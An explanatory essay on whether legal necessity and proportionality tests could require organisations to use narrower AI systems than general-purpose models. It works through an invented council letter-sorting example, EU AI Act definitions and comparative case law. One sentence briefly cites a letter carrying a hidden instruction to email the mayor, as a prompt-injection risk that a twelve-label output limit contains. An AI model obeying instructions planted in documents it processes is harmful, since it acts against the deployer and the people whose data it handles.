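# Whether a deployment needs a general-purpose AI model: legal necessity tests and capability minimization

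## What it means to ask whether a general-purpose model is needed

A general-purpose AI model is trained broadly enough to attempt many different tasks, most of which its developers did not choose in advance. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. Organisations often use such models for small jobs that simpler software can sometimes do, like tagging documents or pulling a date out of a form. Many legal systems have a necessity test, under which a measure that limits someone's rights is unnecessary if a less intrusive one would serve the aim as well. This test, or a new rule modelled on it, might oblige an organisation to choose the simpler software.

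Suppose a city council wants to sort its incoming letters among twelve departments. It has four options.

- **Keyword rules.** Staff write lists of words. A letter containing "recycling" goes to the waste department.
- **A small trained classifier.** Staff collect some thousands of old letters that colleagues have already sorted, and train a small statistical model to predict the department from the wording. It can do nothing else.
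- **A restricted general-purpose model.** The council's software sends each letter to a large language model with a list of the departments, and accepts only one of twelve labels in return.
- **A general-purpose agent.** The council gives a large language model access to its mailbox and records. The agent can look up the sender, forward the letter and perhaps answer it. The European Commission, in its published answers to questions about EU AI law, treats the ability to "execute actions" as part of what makes something an agent.

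The council's deployment purpose, its stated aim in using the system, is to get each letter to the right department. Anything a system can do beyond that is surplus capability. The keyword rules have almost none, and the agent has a great deal. The restricted model is harder to classify because the answer depends on whether one assesses the model or the software around it.

### Model, system and permissions

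Someone who tells the council to use something "less capable" could mean a less capable model, a more restricted system around a capable model, or fewer permissions. The four options differ in all three respects.

| Option | What the model can do | What the system can return | What the system can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | There is no trained model | One of twelve labels | The letter |
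| Trained classifier | Predict a department from wording | One of twelve labels | The letter |
| Restricted general-purpose model | Write, translate, summarise and much else | One of twelve labels | The letter |
| General-purpose agent | Write, translate, summarise and much else | Free text and actions | The mailbox and council records |

If the council replaces the restricted general-purpose model with the trained classifier, it will have a model that cannot draft replies. Nobody trained the classifier to do so, and changing the settings in the council's software would not give it that ability.

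If the council instead starts with an open chat window and limits the permitted answers to twelve labels, it changes the system but not the model. EU law also distinguishes between the two. Recital 97 of the AI Act, which the European Commission quotes, describes models as "essential components of AI systems" that need something more, such as a user interface, to become systems. The twelve-label limit does offer some protection. Because the software accepts only a label, a letter with a hidden instruction to email the mayor can at worst end up in the wrong department. But the full model still processes the full letter, and an employee with access to the settings could probably lift the limit in an afternoon.

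Permissions concern what the system may read, change or send. The council could remove the agent's access to tax records and its right to send mail without changing the model, which would make many serious failures impossible. Permissions have little to do with how sophisticated the software is, so even a keyword script could delete every letter the council holds if it ran under an administrator's account.

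Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, similarly divide the methods of limiting a model into controls on the training data, on the model's weights or internal representations, and on the deployed system. They put tool access in the last group, with filters on inputs and outputs. For legal purposes it seems better to treat permissions separately, since the people who grant access to a mailbox are often not the people who built the software. Siddiqui and colleagues also distinguish removing a capability from suppressing it. A suppressed capability, such as one restricted by the twelve-label limit, is still in the model but does not normally show.

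These distinctions matter when someone drafts a rule. A statute might require public bodies to use the least capable AI system adequate to their purpose. If "capable" refers to the model, the council cannot use the restricted general-purpose model where a trained classifier would sort the letters equally well, and it has to find labelled letters to train one. If it refers to what the system can return, the restricted model complies and the council has no reason to build a classifier. If it refers to permissions, even the agent might comply if the council confined it to a single mailbox.

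The readings also put the burden on different parties. A council that rents a model over the internet generally cannot remove abilities from it. Only the provider, the company that developed the model, can do that. As the deployer, the body that uses the system for a purpose of its own, the council can usually control the surrounding software and nearly always the permissions. Compliance is also harder to check under some readings than others. An auditor can read an access list and test whether the software ever returns a thirteenth answer, but it is much harder to show that a model lacks an ability. Siddiqui and colleagues point to evidence that capabilities can re-emerge after developers have tried to erase them.

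A rule that refers only to "capability" also leaves unclear which harm it is meant to prevent, and different harms need different safeguards. If residents object that an outside company processes letters about their debts and illnesses, limiting the software's answers to twelve labels does not address their objection. Running the software on the council's own computers might, and the council could do that with a classifier or with a general-purpose model whose weights anyone can download. If the fear is that the software will alter records without being told to, restricting its permissions removes most of that risk.

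### The definitions in the EU AI Act

Article 3 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which entered into force in August 2024, defines most of these terms.

Point 63 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition includes models trained on large amounts of data by self-supervision (learning from the data itself, without human labels), but does not require such training. It applies regardless of how the provider puts the model on the market, and it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before their release.

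Point 66 defines a general-purpose AI system as one that is based on a general-purpose AI model and "has the capability to serve a variety of purposes", whether people use it directly or build it into other AI systems.

Point 12 defines the intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including its context and conditions. The provider specifies it in the instructions for use, the sales material and statements, and the technical documentation. Parliament and Council amended the Act in July 2026, but the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves all three definitions unchanged.

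The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025, help determine how much generality is "significant". The law firm Freshfields reports that the final version sets an indicative threshold of training computation, but that a model above it does not count as general-purpose if it can only do a narrow task, such as transcribing speech or enlarging images. A model below the threshold may count if it is broadly competent. Freshfields also describes the ability to generate language as a strong sign of generality. The council's classifier generates no language and performs one task, so it seems very unlikely to qualify.

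The keyword rules may not be an AI system. The Act covers software that "infers" from its input how to produce an output, and a fixed list of words written by staff arguably doesn't do that. But the Act also covers some systems that reason from rules and facts supplied by human experts, so the point is open to dispute.

The restricted general-purpose model is still a general-purpose AI model whatever the council does with it, but the system containing it is probably not a general-purpose AI system. Under the European Commission's *Recital 100*, a system becomes one when integrating the model gives it the capability to serve a variety of purposes, and a program that returns only department names serves one purpose. The agent very likely is a general-purpose AI system. The recital leaves open how firm a restriction has to be. If the council merely instructs the agent to sort letters and do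 nothing else, it is unclear whether the system has lost the capability to serve other purposes or just no longer uses it.

The Act does not define a narrow system. The term usually means a system built to do one or a few defined tasks and unable to do much else. The keyword rules and the classifier are narrow on any view, but people disagree about the restricted model. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) holds that the classification "must follow the model, not the wrapper", which would make the council's sorter general-purpose however few labels it can return.

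### Broad and narrow purposes

Surplus capability is capability beyond what the purpose requires, so what counts as surplus depends on how the purpose is described. If the purpose is to sort letters, the options can be compared mostly by the share of letters that each sends to the right department, and the ability to draft replies is surplus. If the council instead describes its purpose as improving correspondence with residents, drafting replies becomes part of the job, because residents would like quick replies and, in some cases, translations. Keyword rules and the classifier cannot write replies, and the council's own software prevents the restricted model from sending them. The agent therefore wins this comparison, even though no one has shown that it sorts letters better than the others.

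A critic of the agent can also slant the description of its purpose, by making it too narrow. If the purpose is only to "forward each letter to the department it names", nothing beyond keyword rules could be justified. But a tenant may write in Polish about damp, a sick child and unpaid rent, all on one page. If the council needs that letter to reach three departments, and a classifier trained on English letters about single subjects fails with it, then a description of the purpose that leaves out such letters is as slanted as "improve correspondence". I doubt there is a formula for the right level of detail.

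It seems reasonable to give more weight to a purpose that the council wrote down before choosing the software, or one that matches what its post room did before.

The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, which may differ from the council's. A company may sell an assistant for all kinds of office work, and the council may buy it only to sort letters. A necessity test would have to use the council's purpose, because the council's decision is the one that needs justifying.

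Providers have a commercial reason to describe their products broadly, but doing so can bring extra legal duties, according to the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). These duties apply to high-risk systems, which are those used for certain sensitive purposes, such as deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. Under the draft, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes the use that the disclaimer excludes. A deployer may also take on the provider's obligations, for example if a council buys a letter sorter and uses it to assess benefit claims.

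A system that would otherwise be high-risk can be exempt if it performs only a "narrow procedural task". Recital 53 gives the example of a system that "classifies incoming documents into categories". That is almost exactly the council's case, at least for letters that are applications for benefits; the question does not arise for a letter about a missed bin collection. In the draft, the European Commission applies the exemption to software that files visa documents into fixed folders, but not to software that ranks them or marks some as less useful. The exemption also does not cover a sorting component of a larger system, including an agentic one, if the system's combined output materially influences a decision about an individual in a high-risk use.

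The word "narrow" in this exemption describes the task rather than the model. The classifier and the restricted general-purpose model do the same task and would get the same treatment, so the council gains nothing under this exemption by giving up the larger model. The 2026 amendments postponed these high-risk rules to December 2027 for the listed uses.

### What the law requires and what it should require

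Whether the council needs a general-purpose model can be a question about existing law or about what the law, or good practice, should be. The two answers may well differ.

In existing law, proportionality and data protection are more promising sources of a duty to choose the narrower option than the AI Act. Under the proportionality test, a limit on a right must have a legitimate aim and be suitable, necessary and balanced. Data protection law limits personal data to what the purpose requires. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by its research service, describes the Act as regulating systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Neither approach, on its face, involves asking a deployer whether something simpler would have done.

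However, a necessity test compares how far each option intrudes on a right, not how capable each option is, and an ability the model never uses does not obviously intrude on anyone. To argue that the council may not use a model because it can do more than the council needs, one has to show that the extra capability makes the intrusion worse, perhaps because the system draws inferences about residents that a classifier could not, or because it needs more of their data. One also has to show that the narrower option sorts the letters equally well. Worse intrusion looks fairly easy to show for the agent, which reads residents' records. It is much less clear for the restricted model, and a court might find that the restricted model and the classifier intrude to the same degree.

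The other question is whether there should be a rule of capability minimization, the principle that a deployed system should have no more capability than its purpose requires. Such a rule would apply even if the system intruded on no one's rights. In the most direct proposal of this kind, Relins and Birks say that police should adopt general-purpose AI only where it is "necessary, not merely convenient", and should document the finding that no narrow tool was viable. They offer this as a recommendation for governance and do not claim that courts would already enforce it.

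Siddiqui and colleagues also want firm limits on what AI systems can do, but they mostly start from a list of dangerous capabilities. Their example of something to prohibit in every context is detailed guidance on making human pathogens more lethal. Under such a list, the council's restricted model could keep its translation, poetry and legal reasoning. Capability minimization starts instead from what the council needs, which is a single capability, and requires a justification for everything else. That principle is far more demanding, and defending it requires arguing that capabilities nobody has identified as dangerous are still worth removing.

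## The proportionality test and its necessity step

Courts use the proportionality test, which includes necessity as one step, to decide whether the state may limit a right that is not absolute, such as privacy or freedom of expression. Lawyers call such a limit an interference, and the test applies only when there is one. The council in the letter-sorting example would probably interfere with residents' privacy, since its software processes what they write about debts, illnesses and neighbours. It is harder to determine how much each of the four options interferes, and the outcome often depends on this.

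### From Prussian police law to modern constitutions

Proportionality began as a limit on the Prussian police, who in the eighteenth century did most of the state's work on public safety, morals and welfare. Stone Sweet and Mathews (2008), in *Proportionality Balancing and Global Constitutionalism*, trace the idea to jurists such as Carl Gottlieb Svarez, who drafted Prussia's legal code of 1794. The code gave the police the task of taking "the necessary measures" for public peace, security and order, but for decades no court could hold them to the word "necessary". Prussia's Higher Administrative Court, which opened in 1875, eventually did. Arai-Takahashi explains in *Proportionality* that after its Kreuzberg decision of 1882, the court examined whether police measures went further than their objective required. In 1886 it reviewed an order that a landowner remove a post from the edge of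 his property for public safety, and held that the police could only make him light the post after dark.

German courts at this stage looked mainly for a less restrictive means, and did not always weigh the harm against the benefit. In a case before a court in Jena in 1929, a hunter had shot and wounded a fleeing trespasser. The court expressly refused to balance the interests and held the shooting permissible because the hunter had no milder way of stopping the man. Rupprecht Krauss objected in a 1953 dissertation that if necessity were the only measure of legality, a negligible public interest could justify a severe infringement of a right. He wanted to add a further step, "proportionality in the narrow sense". Germany's Federal Constitutional Court separated this step from necessity in 1958, in a case about a Bavarian law on pharmacies, and in 1965 it announced that proportionality had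 constitutional status.

The European Court of Justice adopted three similar requirements, and Article 52 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights now allows limits on the Charter's rights only if they are necessary and proportionate. The European Convention on Human Rights, a separate 1950 treaty with its own court in Strasbourg, permits limits on several rights if they are "necessary in a democratic society". Canada's Supreme Court set out its version of the test in *R. v. Oakes* (1986), interpreting a clause that allows only "reasonable limits" that the state can "demonstrably" justify.

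### The four steps

Some lawyers count three steps and others four, depending on whether they treat the aim as a separate step. Borowski's *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* (2019) describes these as two ways of setting out the same requirements.

The measure must have a legitimate aim. In 2004 Palestinian villagers challenged the route of the barrier that Israel was building in the West Bank. The Supreme Court of Israel, in *Beit Sourik Village Council v. Government of Israel*, held that a military commander could build the barrier for security but not to draw a political border. The council's aim of getting letters to the right department is legitimate.

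The measure must also be suitable, meaning that it helps advance the aim. Few measures fail this step. Alexy's *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality* gives the example of a German law that made falconers pass a shooting examination that did nothing for the proper practice of falconry. *Oakes* also ended at this step. A Canadian statute presumed that anyone caught with drugs meant to traffic in them, and the court found it irrational to infer this from a very small quantity. All four of the council's options would pass, since even keyword rules send many letters to the right place.

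The next step is necessity. German regulations once banned puffed-rice sweets, particularly Easter rabbits and Santa Clauses, because shoppers might mistake them for chocolate. The Constitutional Court struck down the ban in 1980, reasoning that a duty to label the sweets would have protected shoppers equally well and left manufacturers free to sell them.

A measure that passes the earlier steps must also pass the balancing step. Alexy, the German legal theorist whose account of proportionality many courts and scholars follow, holds that the greater the detriment to one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. In the strict version of the test, a measure that fails any step is unlawful, and the court need not consider the remaining steps.

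### Necessity as an efficiency condition

When two means are "broadly speaking, equally suitable" for an aim, Alexy's definition of necessity requires the one that interferes less with the right. Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, gives almost the same definition in *Necessity* (2012), under which a measure is necessary if no hypothetical alternative would harm the right less "while equally advancing the law's purpose".

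In symbols, let E stand for how well an option serves the aim and I for how far it intrudes on the right. A measure M is unnecessary if there is an available alternative A such that

E(A) ≥ E(M) and I(A) < I(M).

A measure fails the necessity step only if an alternative would both intrude less and serve the aim at least as well.

Alexy identifies the necessity test as a case of Pareto optimality, the economic term for a situation in which nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. If labelling protects shoppers as well as a ban does, replacing the ban helps manufacturers without harming shoppers. A judge can remove this needless harm to the manufacturers' right without deciding how much the freedom to sell sweets is worth. If labelling protects shoppers even slightly less well, someone has to decide whether the loss is acceptable. The necessity test can't settle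 that trade-off, and Alexy assigns it to the balancing step.

A law that is broader than its purpose requires looks much like an AI model with more capability than its task needs. Barak describes a 2005 Israeli statute that protected the state from claims for damage its forces caused in conflict areas. The legitimate purpose was to exclude claims for combat damage, but the statute also excluded claims for damage unrelated to combat. The court held that a narrower exemption would have served the purpose with less harm. The unneeded part of the exemption deprived people of compensation claims, whereas an ability the model never uses may not harm anyone. The case therefore may not support the argument that a council that needs a model for sorting should not also buy translation and legal reasoning.

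### The letter sorter in numbers

All the figures below are invented, and so are the arrangements for handling the letters.

| Option | Letters sorted correctly | Misdirected out of 10,000 | Handling of personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 78% | 2,200 | The letter stays on the council's computers |
| Trained classifier | 93% | 700 | The letter stays on the council's computers |
| Restricted general-purpose model | 95% | 500 | An outside company processes the letter |
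| General-purpose agent | 96% | 400 | An outside company processes the letter and the sender's council records |

On these assumptions the classifier intrudes less than the restricted model, and the restricted model less than the agent. (The council also has to use old letters to train the classifier, which is itself a use of personal data. Assume that it removes the names first and that little harm follows.)

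If the council's aim is the highest accuracy it can get, the classifier does not make the restricted model unnecessary. The classifier intrudes less but misdirects 200 more letters in every 10,000, so it is not equally effective. By the same reasoning, the restricted model does not make the agent unnecessary. The agent therefore passes the necessity step, even though it is the most intrusive option and only one percentage point more accurate than the restricted model.

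The result is reversed if the aim is to sort at least 90 per cent of letters correctly, perhaps because the post room used to manage about that. The classifier, the restricted model and the agent all fully achieve this aim, and any accuracy above 90 per cent goes beyond it. The classifier intrudes least of the three, so the other two are unnecessary. A challenger cannot rely on keyword rules, because they sort only 78 per cent of letters correctly.

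So a council can get almost any system through the necessity step by defining its aim as whatever that system does best. The German scholar Peter Lerche raised a version of this problem in 1961, according to Stone Sweet and Mathews. He warned that any measure could appear necessary if the state described its purpose broadly enough, and concluded that a balancing test should follow the necessity test. A challenger could also slant the aim, by choosing 90 per cent as the threshold because the classifier happens to clear it.

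"Equally effective" is also less exact than it sounds. Suppose the council tested the classifier and the restricted model on separate random samples of 1,000 letters and got 93 and 95 per cent. That gap would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it might be due to chance. With samples of 10,000, the same gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance. Alexy's phrase "broadly speaking" lets small differences count as equality, but he gives no figure for how small they must be.

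Under the 90 per cent aim, the classifier rules out the general-purpose model partly because it is less intrusive, as the last column of the table shows. If the council ran the general-purpose model on its own computers instead, the two systems might be equally intrusive, and the classifier would then not rule out the model, however accurate the classifier was.

### How balancing can reject a small gain

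The agent passed the necessity step when the aim was the highest accuracy. It sends 100 more letters out of 10,000 to the right department than the restricted model does, but the council has to give it access to records on the sender of every letter. A court could accept that gain in full and still reject the agent because the gain does not justify the access.

In *Beit Sourik*, the Supreme Court of Israel explained that a court can compare a measure with a somewhat less beneficial alternative, instead of weighing all the measure's benefits against all its harms. The measure is disproportionate if giving up a little of its benefit would substantially reduce the harm. The necessity step cannot reach this result because the alternative is less effective. Barak's chapter *Proportionality stricto sensu (balancing)* (2012) recounts that the court accepted that no less harmful means would have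 achieved the same security, but still found part of the West Bank barrier's route unlawful because it cut residents off from their farmland.

Alexy expresses balancing as a formula. The weight of one principle relative to another is

W₁,₂ = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × W₂ × R₂).

Here I₁ is the intensity of the interference with the right, and I₂ is the loss to the competing aim if the state does not interfere. W₁ and W₂ are the importance of each principle in the abstract, and R₁ and R₂ are the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side. Alexy suggests rating an interference as light, moderate or serious, with values of 1, 2 and 4. A result above 1 favours the right, and a result below 1 favours the measure. A result of exactly 1 is a stalemate, which leaves the choice to the state.

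Suppose a judge rates the routine opening of residents' tax and housing records as serious (4) and the late arrival of 100 letters as light (1). If the other values are equal, the result is 4 and the council has to give up the agent. The restricted model is a closer case. If the judge rates both the transfer of letters to a contractor and the 200 extra misdirected letters as light, the result is 1 and the council may choose either the restricted model or the classifier. If the judge rates the transfer as moderate (2), the result is 2 and the council has to use the classifier.

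The result depends almost entirely on these ratings, and the formula does not supply them. Alexy accepts this and replies that each number stands for a claim that somebody has to defend by argument. His main example is a German case about a satirical magazine that had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and later a "cripple". The Constitutional Court treated the award of damages as a serious interference with free expression. It overturned the award for the first insult because the context was humorous and the harm moderate at most. The second insult did serious harm, which produced a stalemate, and the court upheld the award for it.

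Judges can disagree about such ratings. Barak describes an Israeli law that barred the entry of citizens' spouses from the occupied territories. Five of the eleven justices found the additional security out of proportion to the additional harm, five found it proportionate, and the eleventh thought the law had already failed the necessity step.

*Necessity or Balancing* reports an experiment in which applying the necessity test led to greater protection of rights in policy decisions than applying the balancing test. This may be because people find it easier to reject a measure when someone can point to a concrete alternative.

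### Less or least intrusive, and at what cost

Lawyers sometimes describe the requirement as using a "less" intrusive means and sometimes as using the "least" intrusive one. Dekhuijzen and De Hert (2025) examine the difference in *Clarifying the Necessity Requirement in Proportionality Testing* and regard the debate as far from settled. The two wordings give the same result if a court considers every available and equally effective alternative, since a measure that none of them improves on is the least intrusive one. The results can differ if the court considers only some alternatives. For example, a council that replaces the agent with the restricted model has found a less intrusive means, but under the 90 per cent aim it has not found the least intrusive one, because the even less intrusive classifier would also meet that aim.

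The wording can affect how much work the decision-maker has to do. Barak quotes an Israeli judgment in which the court tells the legislature to begin on the lowest "step" and climb slowly until it reaches a measure that achieves the purpose. A council following that instruction would test keyword rules before anything else. Under the weaker wording, it might only have to address the alternatives a challenger proposes.

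EU data protection law may contain both versions. LSTS, the Brussels research group to which both scholars belong, writes in its summary, *New publication by Paul De Hert and Anja Dekhuijzen*, that a "less intrusive" standard applies when an organisation relies on its legitimate interests to process personal data. The "least intrusive" standard applies to data minimisation, the rule that limits personal data to what the purpose requires. It would be odd for the council, or any other organisation, to have to meet both standards with the same software.

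The cost of the alternative is a separate difficulty. Suppose that labelling old letters and training the classifier would cost £30,000, and that a year's use of the restricted model costs £5,000 (both figures again invented). Even if the two were equally accurate, somebody would have to pay for the classifier. Alexy notes in a footnote that the necessity step presupposes that the choice between the two means affects no other principle or goal. If the milder means harms some third interest, Pareto optimality cannot decide the case and the court has to balance the interests.

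On that view, cost does not automatically rule out the alternative, but a court cannot ignore it either. The court weighs it at the last step, where £25,000 may look small beside the confidentiality of thousands of letters about illness and debt. The same reasoning applies if the classifier handles English letters well but fails with Polish ones. The court must then weigh a third interest, that of residents who write in Polish, so it cannot settle the matter just by finding that the classifier is less intrusive.

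Borowski proposes a wider scheme that would also examine alternatives that are more effective but not the least restrictive, and alternatives that burden other people's rights. He draws on the Kaldor-Hicks criterion, which counts a change as an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do. A court applying this criterion could consider an alternative that leaves some people worse off, but it would have to compare gains and losses, which the ordinary necessity step avoids.

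### Who has to prove it, and how far judges defer

Equal effectiveness is a factual claim, and in a close case the outcome may depend on who has to prove it. In Canada, once a claimant has shown that a law infringes a right, the government must prove that the law is justified (ABlawg, 2009). South Africa's Constitutional Court took the same approach when it abolished the death penalty in *S v Makwanyane* (1995). In Barak's account, the state lost on necessity because it failed to prove that life imprisonment could not achieve the same purposes.

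German law can be much less favourable to the challenger, at least in economic cases. Arai-Takahashi reports that the Constitutional Court has required the challenger's alternative to be effective "unambiguously in every respect", and observes that this may amount to putting the burden of proof on the challenger. Scrutiny is stricter for civil and political rights. De Hert (2024), in *Proportionality in Modern Regulatory States Confused about Priorities*, finds that European doctrine is vaguer than American law about the burden of proof.

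A resident could not realistically prove that a classifier would sort letters as well as a general-purpose model, because only the council has the old letters and knows which departments eventually dealt with them. The resident could not lawfully get this information. If the council carries the burden of proof, it needs a test result, or at least a good reason for not having one. EDRi's *Climate justice action repression vs EU data protection law* notes that EU law already places this burden on police when they collect biometric data, requiring them to verify and demonstrate strict necessity.

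German courts judge the options as they stood when the authority decided, so a better alternative that appears later does not by itself make the decision unlawful. A council that chose the general-purpose model in January would not have acted unlawfully because someone released an excellent classifier in June, but it may need to compare the options again before renewing the contract the following January.

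Even when the state has the burden of proof, judges often accept its view of technical questions. In *Beit Sourik*, the villagers relied on evidence from a group with military experience, which argued that a different route would be safer and less harmful. The Supreme Court of Israel replied that judges were not military experts and could decide only whether a reasonable commander would have chosen the route. It also recognised a "zone of proportionality", within which several measures may be lawful and the authority can choose among them.

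The case for deference seems weaker when judges have to choose among machine learning systems, though they may feel just as unqualified to do so. The council can run two sorting systems on the same thousand letters and count the mistakes, but nobody can rerun a war with the fence on another hill. Courts would still have to defer on some questions, like whether the test letters resembled next year's post or how secure the supplier's computers were.

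### Canada, Strasbourg and the United States

In Canada, the necessity step is called minimal impairment. *Oakes* required a measure to impair the right "as little as possible", and courts have since applied that phrase with some flexibility. The leading example concerns driving licences in Alberta. The province introduced photographs on licences in 1974 but allowed exemptions until 2003, when it made photographs compulsory for everyone. The members of Wilson Colony, a Hutterite community, objected because their religion forbids them to be photographed (Centre for Constitutional Studies, *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony (2009)*, 2009). The province wanted every licence holder's photograph in a facial recognition database so that nobody could obtain a second licence under another name.

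The Supreme Court of Canada, in *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009), upheld the rule by four votes to three. The majority asked whether a less drastic means could achieve the objective "in a real and substantial manner" (quoted in Carters' *Church Law Bulletin No.27*). The alternative did not have to achieve it to exactly the same degree, and the majority warned against accepting an objective defined so strictly that no alternative could meet it. That warning applies directly to a council that defines its aim as the highest accuracy available. The Hutterites still lost on this step because the majority found that a system with exemptions would be less effective against identity theft and would significantly compromise the objective. The majority then sided with the province on balancing as well.

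The European Court of Human Rights uses "necessary" more loosely. According to *Legal Constraints*, a chapter on surveillance law, the word means less than "indispensable" but more than "useful", and an interference must meet a "pressing social need". The court also looks for relevant and sufficient reasons, a fair balance, and sometimes the least intrusive means. Gerards (2023) treats these as separate tests that the court has developed over time. National authorities have a margin of appreciation, a range of choices that the court leaves to them, which is wider for some rights and subjects than for others.

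As a result, a less intrusive alternative is usually one consideration in the overall balance and rarely decides the case. In *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013), about a ban on political advertising on television, the court said that the central question for general measures of that kind was whether the legislature had stayed within its margin of appreciation, not whether it should have adopted less restrictive rules. De Hert and Bouchagiar (2021) criticize the court's flexibility in *Adding and Removing Elements of the Proportionality and Necessity Test to Achieve Desired Outcomes*.

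One exception is *Saint-Paul Luxembourg S.A. v. Luxembourg*, discussed in Strasbourg Observers (2013). An investigating judge ordered a search of a newspaper's offices to find out who had written an article signed "Domingos Martins". The official list of journalists included a very similar name, with the same newspaper given as the employer, and the judge could have checked it first. The court held that the search was unnecessary and found a violation of the right to respect for the home with almost no further discussion. One member of the court, Judge Lemmens, would have preferred to ask whether the government had even tried to show that it could not identify the author without a search. Under this procedural version of the test, a council would only have to show that it had considered the classifier, and the court would not need to decide which system was better.

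American courts mostly use a different method, which Barak (2012), in *Alternatives to proportionality*, calls categorization. They first classify the right and the type of restriction, and the category largely determines how strict the review is. Under strict scrutiny, which applies to most laws that restrict speech because of its content, the government must have a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the US Supreme Court kept a law against online material harmful to minors on hold because the government had not shown that filtering software would be less effective than the law. The Court's reasoning is close to Alexy's test, with the burden of proof on the state.

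Under intermediate scrutiny, a rule can survive even if a less restrictive alternative exists. New York City required performers at a bandshell in Central Park to use the city's sound equipment and technician, to keep the noise down. A court of appeals struck down the rule because the city had less intrusive ways to control the volume. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989). It held that a content-neutral rule on the manner of speech must be "narrowly tailored", but need not be the least restrictive means. It is enough that the government would achieve its interest less effectively without the rule, and that the rule does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

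*McCullen v. Coakley* (2014) made the requirement somewhat stricter. The Supreme Court struck down buffer zones around abortion clinics in Massachusetts and held that the state had to show that measures burdening substantially less speech would fail, not simply that its own choice was easier. These are all speech cases, however, and American law would give less help to a resident worried about the privacy of a letter. In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), about a police department that read an officer's text messages, the Court repeated that a reasonable search need not be the least intrusive one practicable.

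The table applies each approach to the classifier at 93 per cent and the restricted model at 95 per cent, assuming that the council says it wants the highest accuracy and that its use of the model interferes with a right to which the test applies.

| Approach | What the alternative must achieve | Likely result for the restricted model |
|---|---|---|
| Alexy and Barak | The aim, at least equally well | Passes necessity and goes to balancing |
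| Canada | The objective, in a real and substantial manner | Could fail, if the court reads the aim less exactingly |
| Strasbourg | No fixed standard | The classifier is one factor in the balance |
| US strict scrutiny | The aim, at least equally well | Passes on means, but accurate sorting is probably not a compelling interest |
| US intermediate scrutiny | A substantially smaller burden, without failing the aim | Probably passes |

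Jackson argues in *Constitutional Law in an Age of Proportionality* that American law already contains some proportionality principles and would benefit from more. For now, Canadian or German doctrine would support a rule requiring narrower AI systems more than American doctrine would, but even in Canada and Germany the support would come mostly at the balancing stage.

### Whom the test binds

Proportionality binds public authorities directly, because constitutional rights are mainly rights against the state. The EU Charter applies to EU institutions, and to member states when they implement EU law. Canada's Charter applies to legislatures and governments. Legislators are bound as well as officials, and the European Data Protection Supervisor published the *Necessity Toolkit* (2017) to help them assess proposed laws that involve personal data. A city council is plainly covered, even if it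 rents its model from a private company. Having a public body as a customer does not give the company a constitutional duty to design a less capable model.

A private insurer using the same agent to sort similar letters would usually have no such duty either. German law complicates this a little, because the Constitutional Court held in its *Lüth* judgment of 1958 that judges must interpret private law in the spirit of constitutional rights, which they do by balancing. Arai-Takahashi goes further and describes proportionality as established between citizens as well as between citizen and state. Even so, a customer would normally need a rule of private law for the judge to interpret, and could not sue the insurer simply for failing to use the least intrusive means.

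Some statutes extend the test to private deployers. EU data protection law permits many uses of personal data only where they are necessary for a specified purpose, and it makes no general exception for companies. Under EU employment law, which also covers private employers, a neutral rule that puts groups such as older or disabled workers at a particular disadvantage must be appropriate and necessary for a legitimate aim. Each statute determines which interests count and what the organisation has to compare.

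The imported test may have lost some of its conditions. Novovic, in *Response to EDPB Recommendations*, objects that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, has reduced a three-part test for private companies to whether "any less intrusive alternative is conceivable". If that is accurate, the insurer could fail the test because of an alternative that nobody sells or that sorts letters badly. Neither kind of alternative would count against a council whose software faced only the constitutional test, which requires the alternative to be available and to work equally well.

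## Courts that limited the analytical methods police may use

Judges who review surveillance usually ask what data the state collects, about whom, and how long it keeps them. Some European courts also consider what software can work out from the data. If courts considered only the data, they could never prefer a narrower AI system on necessity grounds to a broader one that read the same records, because both would intrude equally. The fullest account of this approach is the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023), a judgment on police software in the states of Hesse and Hamburg.

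### Police data analysis in Hesse and Hamburg

In 2017 Hesse bought Gotham, an analysis platform made by the American company Palantir, and ran it under the name hessenDATA. The platform joined three police databases that officers had searched separately. It also took in telephone traffic records, data from seized mobile phones and the police's internal messages. Hesse argued that serious threats could go unnoticed while this information was held in unconnected systems. It cited the nationwide murders by the NSU, a neo-Nazi group, which had exposed the poor flow of information between authorities.

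One of the three databases, a case management system, held records on witnesses, people who had reported crimes and people involved in traffic accidents. Hesse's interior ministry told the Court that nobody in that system was "uninvolved" in the police sense, because anyone with a record was by definition involved in something. About 2,100 people had access to hessenDATA, and they used it in around 14,000 cases a year.

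Hesse gave the platform its own legal basis in 2018. Hamburg passed a nearly identical provision in 2019 but never used it. Both laws let the police analyse stored data to avert a danger to certain protected interests, or as a precaution against serious crime before any particular danger had appeared. The precautionary power accounted for 12,000 of Hesse's 14,000 cases. The Court found the constitutional complaints admissible only against that power, so it did not rule on the power to avert a danger.

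### When analysis is an interference of its own

German constitutional law protects informational self-determination, which is roughly a person's right to decide how others use information about them. The Court held that hessenDATA could interfere with this right by reusing data for purposes beyond the one the police had collected it for, and by producing new knowledge about people.

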